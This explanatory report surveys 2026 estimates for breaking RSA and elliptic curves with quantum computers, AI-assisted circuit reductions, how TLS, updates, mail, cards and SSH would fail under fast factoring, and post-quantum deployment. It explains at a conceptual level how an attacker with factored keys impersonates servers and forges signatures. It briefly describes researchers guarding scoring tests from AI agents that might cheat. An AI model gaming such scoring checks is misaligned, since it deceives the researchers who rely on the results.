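The reductions in 2026 came mostly from different hardware and error-correcting codes. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate to under 100,000 physical qubits by using LDPC codes, which pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. It still assumes a 0.1% error rate and a microsecond cycle. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called the claim entirely plausible, though he hadn't checked the details. His main worry was that these codes require measurements across distant qubits, which is especially hard with superconducting chips.

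Madelyn Cain and colleagues proposed a machine that uses only about 10,000 atoms as qubits. Atoms are slow because each round of error correction takes about a millisecond. Sharma and Lau reconstructed the timing in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) and found that the smallest versions of the machine would take decades or longer to factor one modulus.

In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that factoring RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits. Most of the team works at Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits. Qubits suffer two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips, and a cat qubit's design makes bit flips exponentially rarer as its energy goes up. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, error correction only has to handle phase flips. For RSA-2048, this requires a qubit to go about 100 years without a bit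 flip, far longer than anyone has measured. With one bit flip an hour, the estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time per modulus | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% error, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, May 2025 | just under 1 million | about 3.5 days | the same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | about 100,000 | about 16 days with 107,000 qubits | the same, plus links between distant qubits |
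| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 11,000 to 13,000 | 28 to 121 years | atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase-flip error, 1-microsecond cycle, no bit flips |

Sharma and Lau calculated the times for 2025, February and March. The figures do not form a single line of progress, since the smallest ones depend either on hardware properties that nobody has demonstrated or on very long running times. Using more cat qubits would shorten the computation, and about 611,000 of them would factor a modulus in an hour and a quarter.

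### Elliptic curves need a smaller computation

A quantum computer would probably break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys before 2048-bit RSA keys. People use short keys with elliptic curves because even those are very hard for ordinary computers to break, but the computing resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on key length.

At the end of March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits with a 0.1% error rate could, in minutes, break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. The computation takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. At that speed, a thief could intercept a Bitcoin payment and redirect it before the network recorded it. A slower machine, such as one whose qubits are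 atoms, could attack only keys that had been public for a long time.

The group, most of whom work at Google, withheld the circuits. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets others verify, without seeing the circuit, that a circuit of the stated size passes its tests. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used bugs in the proof software to forge a proof for a better circuit that it didn't have. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

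Keeping the circuits secret caused little delay, as *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) presented alternatives in June. A recent design by Häner and colleagues needs 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates, according to *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Its gate count is less than a hundredth of that in Gidney's attack on RSA-2048. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the elliptic-curve attack would take at most about 30,000 cat qubits and an hour.

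### The hardware

Gidney writes on his blog that gate error rates have fallen from around 10% to around 0.1% since 1996, so the error rate that most of these estimates assume is no longer speculative. But the machines are still too small. Google's Willow chip of December 2024 had 105 qubits, enough for one logical qubit that failed about once in 700 rounds of error correction. In 2025 a group at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms in place at once, but did not run an error-corrected computation on them. Newer machines may well have exceeded both figures, but these two were very far from a working attack.

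These attacks require very reliable logical qubits. One run of Gidney's 2025 circuit applies about 700 million Toffoli gates while keeping 1,399 logical qubits intact. Multiplying the two numbers gives roughly a trillion chances for an error, so a logical qubit has to fail less than once in a trillion gate steps. A full attack takes about nine runs. The elliptic-curve design by Häner and colleagues has about 57 billion chances for an error. Guang and colleagues show how to split that attack into 102 shorter runs, each with about a quarter as many chances for an error, but the total work is almost nine times as much. That tradeoff might be worthwhile on an early, unreliable machine.

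Pappalardo and colleagues expect RSA-2048 to become a practical test for quantum computers only in a few years. They suggest an easier milestone, a 512-bit Diffie–Hellman problem that uses all the same components and would take 6,656 cat qubits about 21 minutes. An ordinary computer can solve it too, but a quantum solution would be a useful warning. Small demonstrations are much less informative. In April 2026 the company Project Eleven gave a prize for recovering a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on quantum hardware, but a key that short has only 32,768 possible values. Gidney criticized the prize harshly, but he also considers it a legitimate concern that quantum computers could threaten cryptography before the end of the decade.

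### What AI changed in the attack on RSA-2048

Infosecurity Magazine reported that a paper published on 23 November 2026 used AI to make the quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient and might bring forward "Q-day", when quantum computers can break today's public-key schemes. The paper is almost certainly *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, by a group in Beijing and dated 22 November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced its main improvements.

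The researchers started from Gidney's 2025 circuit. It reads the exponent $x$ a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits and each of the small primes it fetches a precomputed number from a table. Sharma and Lau attribute 55% of the circuit's Toffoli gates to these lookups. A lookup addressed by $w$ bits uses about $2^w$ Toffoli gates no matter how long the entry is, and every prime uses the same address. One lookup can therefore fetch entries for many primes with about as many Toffoli gates as it would use for one. The new circuits share each lookup among as many as 24 primes.

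Sharing requires more qubits because the circuit must keep a 26-qubit running total for every prime in the batch. One way the model limited this growth was to use a single output register that delivers the 24 entries in turn, so the circuit doesn't need room for all of them at once. The model also redesigned the arithmetic, which cut a division step from 504 Toffoli gates per prime to an average of 238, and the step that adds each prime's contribution to the final total from 1,183 to 653.

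Among the AI's circuits with the same precision as Gidney's, the one with the fewest Toffoli gates uses 961 million, 78.6% fewer than the best version of his design. However, it needs 2,485 logical qubits, while his published version needs 1,435 when counted the same way. The product of qubits and gates, a rough measure of total effort, fell by 70.1% at best. The AI made the attack much shorter but hardly reduced the minimum number of logical qubits, which fell from 1,323 in Gidney's smallest circuit to 1,306.

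*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* gives no count of physical qubits, and the run time won't fall as much as the number of Toffoli gates. The circuits that share lookups heavily use many more of the easier gates, up to about 90 for each Toffoli. Sharma and Lau, working with Claude, independently had the same idea of sharing lookups, and did so among up to eight primes. They estimate that a six-prime version on superconducting hardware would cut the time from 3.5 days to 1.5 but raise the number of physical qubits from 0.98 million to 1.33 million. On the smallest atom-based machine, the shared lookups make the attack slower.

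This kind of work suits AI agents because an ordinary computer can check the results. Testing an arbitrary quantum circuit becomes infeasible beyond roughly 40 qubits. But *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the arithmetic inside Shor's algorithm turns each string of bits into exactly one other string. A simulator can therefore run this arithmetic on sample inputs and check the answers. An agent can propose a change, get a score within seconds or minutes, and try again.

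*ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to shrink the circuit that adds two points on Bitcoin's curve, the part of the elliptic-curve attack that requires the most computation. More than 100 people entered, most with no background in quantum computing, and their AI coding agents roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates. Guang and colleagues report that by late November the entries had lowered the product of qubits and gates by 86%.

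Testing a circuit on sample inputs can miss errors. The Beijing group's compressed registers overflow about once in ten billion cases, too rarely for random tests to detect, so the researchers bounded that probability mathematically. They also kept the scoring rules and tests out of the model's reach. One of the model's candidate circuits gave correct outputs but left out a sign change that applies to the whole quantum state, which a separate check on signs caught. The error would have had no visible effect in an ordinary run, but it could have mattered if a larger circuit had used this one as a controlled step. Another bug stayed hidden because the test happened to use 624 primes, which divide evenly into batches of 13. Sharma and Lau built circuits designed to cheat and checked that their own scoring program rejected them.

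These advances bring Q-day somewhat closer, but by less than one might expect from the percentages. By the same multiplication as before, one run of the new 2,433-qubit circuit has about half as many chances to fail as one run of Gidney's. Halving that number helps only modestly, because error correction suppresses failures exponentially as builders add physical qubits. The larger reductions in machine size came from new codes and new kinds of qubit. AI may come to matter more in those areas, but its published gains are in circuits.

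### Two routes to the same factors

Shor's algorithm for factoring on a quantum computer is already known, and the uncertainty is about engineering a machine that can run it. AI can help incrementally, since each gate it removes from the circuit makes the algorithm easier to run. A fast method for ordinary computers may not exist, and if one does, small improvements to the number field sieve are unlikely to lead to it.

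The quantum route should also give more warning than a fast classical method. Someone has to build a machine with tens of thousands of qubits or more, and companies advertise their progress towards it. I would not rely too heavily on this warning, because the number of qubits required is falling while the hardware improves. If a laboratory already had a reliable machine of 100,000 qubits when a new paper lowered the requirement from a million to 90,000, it could break keys with only a change of software. Governments can also build these machines in secret. Still, a classical method could give no warning at all, because the computers to run it are already in data centres.

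The two routes would break different things. A large quantum computer defeats RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves, probably with the curves first. A classical factoring method would probably weaken traditional Diffie–Hellman too, but it need not touch elliptic curves, and many systems could switch to those quickly. (That fallback is only as good as the curves themselves, which Valsorda already suspects of having a separate weakness.)

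Longer RSA keys are a poor defence against the quantum attack. Gidney estimates that going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits would slightly less than double the number of logical qubits needed, to 2,692, and multiply the number of Toffoli gates by about six. By contrast, going from 2,048 to only 3,072 bits multiplies the computation needed by the classical number field sieve by four million. The protection longer keys would give against a new classical method depends on how quickly the computation it needs grows with key length.

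At 3.14 days per modulus, one quantum computer could break about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully. A classical factoring program, however, can be copied to any number of machines, and if it needed little computing power, thousands of attackers could use it within days of publication.

Publishing the factors of a 2,048-bit challenge number would not reveal whether a quantum computer or a classical algorithm had found them. Pappalardo and colleagues consider such a factorization strong evidence of a quantum computer, because no known classical algorithm could do it. A secret classical algorithm would undermine that inference, and defenders would then have to decide whether elliptic curves were still safe without knowing what had broken RSA.

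## What a secure channel depends on and which parts would fail

Suppose someone can factor 2,048-bit moduli in minutes on ordinary computers, while schemes that don't depend on factoring remain as secure as before. Recordings of most modern web traffic would stay unreadable, because browsers and servers now rarely use RSA to agree on encryption keys. But browsers could no longer reliably verify which server they were connected to, and attackers could forge software signatures from any company that signs with RSA.

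### One web connection, step by step

Browsers connect to https addresses using a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) specifies the current version. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity. After that, both sides encrypt everything they send.

The browser's opening message contains a random number, a list of ciphers it supports and a key share. With the elliptic-curve scheme X25519, the browser picks a secret number $r$ and sends the point $rG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on the curve. The server picks its own secret $s$ and sends back $sG$. Both can now compute the same point, because

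$$r(sG) = s(rG) = rsG.$$

An eavesdropper sees $rG$ and $sG$, and the only known way to get $rsG$ from them is to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which factoring does not help with. TLS 1.3 also allows traditional Diffie–Hellman, which a new factoring method would probably weaken, but browsers prefer the elliptic-curve version.

Many connections now use hybrid key exchange, which combines two schemes. The browser sends an ML-KEM public key with its X25519 curve point, and the server uses the ML-KEM key to send back a second secret. Both sides then mix the two secrets into one. *Hybrid key exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2025) defines the goal as security even if attackers break all but one of the component schemes. Neither X25519 nor ML-KEM relies on factoring being hard.

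At this point the browser shares a secret with whoever answered its opening message, which could be anyone who intercepted it. So the server next sends its certificate. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the chain behind it. A certificate authority (CA) signs the site's certificate with an intermediate key, and the holder of a root key has signed the certificate for that intermediate key. The root certificate comes with the browser. The browser checks every signature up the chain. Factoring matters here because any of those signatures may be an RSA signature.

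The server proves that the certificate is its own by signing the handshake so far, including both key shares, with the matching private key. The certificate alone isn't enough, because anyone can get a copy by visiting the site. If someone had replaced a key share in transit, the browser's copy of the handshake would differ from the server's and the signature check would fail. If the certificate contains an RSA key, the security of this signature also depends on factoring being hard.

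The remaining steps don't use public-key cryptography. Both sides run the shared secret through a hash function to derive several keys. Each sends a short code, computed from one of those keys and the handshake messages, to confirm that they saw the same messages. They then encrypt the data with a symmetric cipher, either AES or ChaCha20.

In this connection, RSA is used only to authenticate the server. Someone who knew every RSA private key in the certificate chain but had only a recording of the traffic would learn nothing about the shared secret.

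### Old recordings

Versions of TLS up to 1.2 also offered a simpler method, RSA key transport. The browser chose a secret by itself, encrypted it with the RSA key in the server's certificate and sent the result to the server.

With the earlier toy key (modulus 3233, exponent 17), a browser that chose the secret 65 would have sent 2790. An eavesdropper who stored the connection has 2790, the certificate containing 3233 and 17, and all the encrypted data that followed. Years later, the eavesdropper factors 3233, computes the private key 2753 and uses it to turn 2790 back into 65. The eavesdropper can then derive the session's keys and read the data in a fraction of a second.

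By factoring a server's RSA key once, an attacker can decrypt every recorded session in which a browser used that key for key exchange, and sites often kept the same key for a year or more. The attacker doesn't have to contact the server, so this works even if the server no longer exists. The September 2026 attack on unpadded RSA needs a device that still answers queries.

A rich attacker could already decrypt some of these recordings. According to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, the minimum acceptable RSA key size rose to 1,024 bits in 2012 and to 2,048 bits only in 2014. At the earlier estimate of $32 million for a 1,024-bit modulus, a government could afford to decrypt a few valuable sessions from 2012 with existing methods, while fast factoring would make all of these recordings cheap to decrypt.

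### Forward secrecy

TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key transport, and Rescorla writes that every public-key exchange left in the protocol provides forward secrecy. With forward secrecy, recorded traffic stays unreadable even if an attacker later learns the server's long-term private key. In the handshake above, the server uses its long-term key only to sign. The secrecy comes from $r$ and $s$, which the two sides choose afresh and then delete.

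The server has to delete $s$, because any old values it keeps to save time or writes to a log become extra long-term keys that someone could steal. The July 2026 text of the standard forbids reusing a key share across connections.

Forward secrecy also assumes that the key exchange holds. If somebody breaks X25519, an eavesdropper can compute $r$ from the recorded $rG$, even though the browser deleted it. Attackers who can't read traffic today therefore have a reason to store it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already doing this. People usually discuss the practice in connection with quantum computers, but a classical factoring method would also let attackers decrypt recorded sessions that used RSA key transport. The harm depends on whether the contents are still sensitive, which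 a bank password from 2012 probably isn't but an informant's name may be.

The threat to recordings is also why companies upgraded encryption first and left signatures for later, as IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* (2026) explains. The US government set its deadlines in the same order. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* gives the deadlines for the government's most valuable systems as the end of 2030 for key establishment and the end of 2031 for signatures.

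Upgrading key exchange before authentication made sense when the threat was a quantum computer that everyone could see coming. Fast classical factoring would threaten authentication, where the upgrade is still unfinished. IBTimes UK reports that most browser connections to the network company Cloudflare already have post-quantum encryption but still depend on classical certificates. After the December 2026 warnings about current public-key schemes, Valsorda (2026) wrote in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that post-quantum authentication had gone from "a later thing to a now thing", though he would still fix key exchange first.

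### An attacker in the path

A passive attacker only listens. An active attacker can also hold back messages, change them and insert new ones, for example by running a café's Wi-Fi, working inside an internet provider or diverting traffic at a router. Fast factoring would not help a passive attacker read a TLS 1.3 connection that uses an RSA certificate, but it would let an active attacker impersonate the server and read or change everything sent over the connection.

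An active attacker prepares by visiting the site, copying its certificate and factoring the modulus. This takes a few minutes and needs no contact with any victim. When a victim's browser later sends its opening message, the attacker intercepts it and replies with their own key share. They then send the site's genuine certificate and sign the handshake with the private key computed from the factors. Every check in the browser succeeds, so the victim sees the right address and no warning. The attacker also opens an ordinary connection to the real site and relays traffic between the site and the victim, reading passwords and changing payment details.

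Rescorla states that TLS gives no security to handshakes that take place after an attacker has the server's signature key. Returning browsers are not protected either. They can reuse a secret from an earlier visit instead of checking the certificate again, but servers are allowed to refuse this and ask for a full handshake, so an attacker posing as the server can do the same.

Hybrid key exchange doesn't help either, because the browser agrees on the quantum-resistant secret with the attacker.

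Some company networks limit what the attacker can do by also requiring the user's device to hold a certificate and sign the handshake. The device's signature covers the attacker's key share, so the attacker can't pass the signature on to the real server, where the key shares are different. The attacker can still show the victim a fake site but can't use the victim's login, as long as the device's certificate and the chain above it contain no RSA keys.

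The table compares four cases. The attacker can factor 2,048-bit moduli and do nothing else that is new.

| Case | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic recorded in 2012, RSA key transport | The recording | Readable in full, along with every other recorded session under the same key |
| TLS 1.3 session of 2026, RSA certificate, recorded only | No use for the recording | Stays closed if the browser and server used elliptic curves or a hybrid |
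| The same session with an active attacker | A place in the network path at the time, and the server's key factored beforehand | The attacker reads and alters everything |
| End-to-end encrypted message that uses no RSA | No use for the recording | Stays closed |

In the last row, end-to-end encryption means that only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, and the company in between passes on scrambled data. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) lists Signal and WhatsApp among the systems that have long used Curve25519, the curve behind X25519, by default. Their messages would be safe from factoring, but not from the weakness that Valsorda suspects in 256-bit curves.

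The parts of a messaging app outside the message encryption could still be vulnerable. When a user writes to a new contact, the app fetches that contact's public key from the company's server. If the connection to the server depends on an RSA certificate, an active attacker could replace the contact's key with their own and read whatever the user sends. People who compare key fingerprints by phone or in person would notice the substitution, but most people don't compare them.

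### Why a site can't protect itself by dropping RSA

An attacker with a fast factoring method can impersonate a bank even if the bank's certificate and its CA use only elliptic curves, with no RSA keys anywhere in the chain.

Browsers trust dozens of certificate authorities (CAs), and nearly all of them can issue a certificate for any website. An attacker can therefore pick any trusted CA with a 2,048-bit RSA key, factor that key and use it to sign a certificate that pairs a bank's name with the attacker's own public key. The browser accepts the certificate because it chains to a trusted root, and has no way to check whether the bank would have used that CA. Even if the bank stops using RSA, its customers remain exposed until browsers stop accepting RSA signatures from all CAs.

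Still, the bank's choice makes the attack easier to detect. Several browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with signed receipts from public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. An attacker who forges a certificate must either submit it to the logs, where the bank can find it, or forge the receipts. The logs generally sign with elliptic-curve keys, so factoring alone isn't enough to forge a receipt. For this reason, Mozilla expects that an adversary would find it hard to use a stolen CA key unnoticed.

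If the bank's own certificate contains an RSA key, the attacker can factor that key and present the genuine certificate with its genuine receipts. This creates no new certificate, so the logs contain no evidence of the attack. A site that stops using RSA forces the attacker to leave evidence, but that evidence may turn up only after customers have lost money.

Browser makers are moving some sites towards RSA. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject chains in which a CA key uses the 256-bit curve P-256. Replacement certificates must come from CAs that use RSA or the larger curve P-384, all the way up to the root. This is sensible if 256-bit curves are the weak point. The move to RSA would prove unfortunate if a fast factoring method followed, although such a method would also let attackers forge RSA chains for sites still on 256-bit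 curves.

### Software, mail, cards and logins

Business Standard lists software updates, secure e-mail and virtual private networks among the other uses of RSA. The damage to each depends on whether it uses RSA to encrypt or to sign.

Signed software updates are probably the most dangerous case. Phones, computers and routers install an update if its signature matches a public key that the manufacturer has built in. Anyone who factors an RSA update key can sign any program as the manufacturer, and the device will run it with full privileges. The attacker still has to deliver the program by intercepting the download, taking over a server that distributes updates or persuading the user to install it. Malware found in 2012 used interception to deliver a program with a forged Microsoft signature. A factored update key is worth more to an attacker than a factored website key because it gives lasting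 control of the machine instead of access to one session.

Secure boot applies the same check earlier. When a computer starts, its built-in code verifies the signature on the first program it loads, and that program verifies the next. An attacker with a forged signature and either physical access to the device or administrator rights on it can install code beneath the operating system. That code survives even if the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls everything. Owners could use the same forgery to run their own software on locked phones and game consoles.

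The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers, in a chain that starts from a single root key, and the root has used 2,048-bit RSA since 2010. An attacker who factored that key could forge signed answers for any name below it. This adds little to attacks on web browsing, since an attacker in the network path can already redirect traffic. But some mail servers rely on DNSSEC to identify the keys other mail servers use. CAs also look up DNS records to check that an applicant controls a domain, so an attacker who can feed a CA forged answers could obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site.

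Encrypted mail, like the TLS connections of 2012, lacks forward secrecy. The two common systems, OpenPGP and S/MIME, encrypt each message's symmetric key with the recipient's public key, and people keep those key pairs for years. If the recipient's key is an RSA key, an attacker who factors its modulus can read every old message encrypted to it that they have a copy of, including messages from the 1990s in a stolen mailbox. The attacker could also sign new mail as the victim. People could disown contracts they had signed with RSA by claiming that someone else forged the signature.

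Fast factoring would break only some of the protections on payment cards. A chip card uses RSA to prove to a shop's terminal that it is genuine, through a chain of keys from the card network to the bank to the card. The standard limits these keys to 1,984 bits, so all of them could be factored. A criminal could factor a bank's key, which terminals read from every card the bank issues, and use it to make cards that no bank issued. But when the terminal goes online, the bank checks a separate code that the card computes with a symmetric key, and a counterfeit can't produce that code. The fraud would work only where terminals accept payments offline, as some do at ticket gates and on aircraft. Some cards also use RSA to encrypt the PIN between the keypad and the chip, and a criminal who factored that key could read the PIN using a hidden tap in the terminal.

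Administrators log in to remote servers with the SSH protocol, and many identify themselves with a key pair instead of a password. If the pair is RSA, an attacker who has the public key could factor it and log in from anywhere, without intercepting traffic or needing the victim to do anything. Public keys are often easy to find. For example, the code-hosting site GitHub publishes those of its users. Recorded SSH sessions would mostly stay unreadable, because SSH, like TLS 1.3, uses fresh keys for each connection.

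How fast factoring would affect a virtual private network depends on the product. WireGuard uses Curve25519 and no RSA. Other products authenticate with RSA certificates, so an attacker could impersonate the company's gateway in the same way they could impersonate a website.

### What would still work

The symmetric parts of all these systems would be unaffected. Factoring has no known connection to AES, ChaCha20 or the standard hash functions, and the data on an encrypted laptop would stay locked if its key comes from a password and a chip. Business Standard makes a similar point about stored passwords and files. But an attacker who breaks RSA can often recover the symmetric key and decrypt the data, however strong the cipher is.

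Several kinds of digital signature would remain secure. The hash-based standard SLH-DSA is the most conservative choice, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA-2048 and 64 for a 256-bit elliptic curve. This size is acceptable for a firmware update that a device checks once a month, but a nuisance in a web handshake with several signatures. ML-DSA signatures are smaller, starting at 2,420 bytes.

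The lattice schemes would also survive. Anthropic reported no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice scheme, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's November statement, which thezvi reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

Elliptic-curve cryptography would be the quickest replacement if only factoring had failed. But an AI system that found a fast factoring method might also have found other results, and those might not be public.

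This uncertainty is a reason to use hybrids even though neither half relies on factoring. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Daniel Bernstein compares the elliptic-curve half, X25519, to a seat belt. His strongest argument is that a mathematically sound scheme can still leak keys through its software. The reference code for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency patches against attacks that measure how long it takes to run. Keeping X25519 adds only 64 bytes to each exchange.

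Others want to standardize ML-KEM on its own for TLS, and the working group responsible was voting on this in June 2026. Bernstein quotes a supporter who argues that no known attack exploits ML-KEM's extra structure to beat general lattice attacks. He answers with a February 2026 paper that claims to save a few bits by exploiting that structure. Saving a few bits is far from a break, but it undercuts the supporter's claim as worded. The review group favors combining schemes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes its advice to choose ones with "different mathematical foundations". If a fast factoring method ever appeared suddenly, it would show that one foundation can fail without warning, which is a reason to combine them.

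### Longer RSA keys

The traditional response to progress in factoring is a longer key. That works against the number field sieve, but it would not work against a polynomial-time method that is already practical. Suppose the method needs $b^k$ operations for a modulus of $b$ bits and takes ten minutes on a machine that does ten billion operations a second. That comes to about $6 \times 10^{12}$ operations, or $2^{42.5}$. Since 2,048 is $2^{11}$,

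$$2^{11k} = 2^{42.5},\qquad k \approx 3.9.$$

Doubling the key length then multiplies the attacker's work by $2^{3.9}$, or about 15. It also multiplies the owner's work by up to eight, because the computation needed for an RSA private-key operation grows with roughly the cube of the key length. Each doubling therefore raises the ratio of the attacker's work to the owner's by less than a factor of two. At 16,384 bits, a signature takes about 500 times as much computation as it does now, and the attack takes about three weeks on one machine, or half an hour on a thousand machines if the work divides evenly.

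The exponent could be somewhat higher if the formula also has a constant factor well below one. A fast method that isn't polynomial might slow down more steeply as keys get longer, in which case longer keys would delay attackers significantly. Nobody could rely on that until they had studied the method. Longer keys also don't protect traffic that has already been recorded, or chips with a fixed maximum key size.

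### Authenticating the repair

Replacing RSA requires sending new software to billions of devices, many of which use an RSA signature to verify updates. Once attackers can forge that signature, a device can't distinguish the manufacturer's fix from malware disguised as one. Users anxious to update after hearing the news would be easy targets.

Manufacturers with enough warning can use their RSA signature, while it is still trustworthy, to send one last update that installs a new public key for a different scheme and tells the device to ignore RSA. Devices that are switched off or in a warehouse at the time will miss the update and still trust the old key when they are turned on. A laboratory that found a fast factoring method would therefore have good reason to tell manufacturers long before the public, though this helps only if no attacker has already found the same method.

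Some update systems are better protected. Mozilla checks Firefox updates and add-ons mostly with P-384 and RSA-4096. If a program requires valid signatures from both an elliptic-curve key and an RSA key, an attacker has to forge both, but if it accepts either one, forging the weaker is enough. RSA-4096 alone would provide little protection, since by the calculation above an attacker could factor the key in about two and a half hours.

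Browsers can also block individual certificates quickly. In autumn 2026 browser makers blocked eight certificates with weak keys from the Indian authority eMudhra, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026). Mozilla protected Firefox users within three hours of the disclosure. Blocking eight certificates disrupts almost no one, but after a factoring break browsers would have to reject RSA altogether, and every site with an RSA key in its chain would be unreachable until it got a new certificate. The new certificate would have to use elliptic curves, since Mozilla notes that no publicly trusted CA issues post-quantum certificates yet. Chrome's action against P-256 gives site operators and CAs a little over three months to switch, and an attacker who needs minutes per key could break many keys in that time.

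Without a trustworthy signature, people can still use a hash function to check a software update. The manufacturer publishes the 64-character fingerprint of the genuine update through channels that are hard to fake all at once, such as newspapers, television and its own shops. The user downloads the file from anywhere, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the published one. This works for a careful administrator with a few hundred servers, but most households are unlikely to do it for a thermostat.

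A software update cannot fix a chip that holds its manufacturer's RSA key in permanent memory, because the chip will accept that key for as long as it exists. IBTimes UK reports an NSA warning that firmware signatures and such built-in trust can be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. The owner of a car, pacemaker or electricity meter with such a key would have to replace the part or keep the device away from anyone who might send it an update.

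## Where RSA is still used and how fast it is being replaced

RSA has almost disappeared from the key exchange that protects web traffic, but it still signs most website certificates. Post-quantum key exchange has spread quickly since 2025, while two scans in 2026 found no post-quantum certificates. A fast factoring method would therefore weaken certificates, the part of web security that has changed least.

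### Key exchange on the web

The longest series of measurements comes from Cloudflare, which tracks the share of requests to its network that use hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM. In early 2025 the share was over 35% of non-automated traffic, according to Patton and Schwabe. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that it passed half in the last week of October 2025, and Cloudflare (2026) put it at over 65% in April 2026. The latest figure, from December 2026, is 73% of the browser connections that people start, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

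Other ways of counting give lower numbers. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* uses Cloudflare's data but includes bots, and puts the share at 57.3% of all requests for July to September 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) counts domains instead of traffic and found hybrid key exchange on 49.3% of them in June.

Cloudflare's headline figure also covers only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare often passes the request on to the customer's own machine, the origin server, over a second connection. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks origin servers with daily scans, and Tom's Hardware reports that only 18% of them support post-quantum key exchange. A page can therefore travel from the origin server to Cloudflare without post-quantum encryption, even if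 the connection to the browser uses it.

Exposure to factoring depends on how much traffic could still use RSA key transport, which TLS 1.3 dropped. These percentages don't measure that, because most of the remaining connections use elliptic curves. According to TechnologyChecker, TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a transport protocol with the same handshake, account for 93.9% of web traffic. So at most about 6% of the traffic Cloudflare sees could use RSA to send keys. The true share is probably much smaller, since TLS 1.2 also offers elliptic-curve key exchange.

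### Certificates

*Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) collected certificates from every website and mail server in its sample that responded. RSA signatures appeared on 2,583 of 4,063 website certificates (64%) and 3,834 of 3,858 mail-server certificates (99%). The rest had elliptic-curve signatures. The June study of domains found 56.9% RSA and 43.1% elliptic curves.

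The UK figures are for the type of signature that the certificate authority (CA) put on each certificate, which can differ from the type of the site's own key. For example, a site with an elliptic-curve key may have a certificate signed with RSA.

Even these percentages understate the exposure, because one factored CA key also endangers sites that don't use RSA, and root keys last for decades. DigiCert Global Root G2, for example, has a 2,048-bit RSA key and expires in 2038.

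Post-quantum certificates are late partly because of their size. A typical handshake carries five signatures (the server's own, two in the certificate chain and two log receipts) and two public keys. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, that comes to

$$5 \times 2{,}420 + 2 \times 1{,}312 = 14{,}724\ \text{bytes},$$

which is close to the 15 kilobytes that Tom's Hardware gives.

Cloudflare and Google want to avoid most of this with Merkle Tree Certificates. A CA arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top hash. The browser fetches the signed top hashes in the background, and a website sends just the hashes that link its certificate to one of them. For a batch of a million certificates, that takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The server's signature and public key bring the total to about 4,400 bytes. Cloudflare has finished a trial with Chrome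 and plans to issue the first of these certificates in early 2027, and the makers of most other large browsers have announced support, according to IT-Administrator.

### Why signatures lag

Key exchange involves only the two ends of a connection. Browsers update themselves, and a large hosting company can switch on a new scheme for all its customers at once. The UK study has good evidence for this from models that predict which websites supported post-quantum key exchange. Given one site that did and one that didn't, a model using only each site's provider ranked the supporting site higher about 96% of the time. A model using only the type of organization that owned each site, such as a bank or a university, did so 57% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance.

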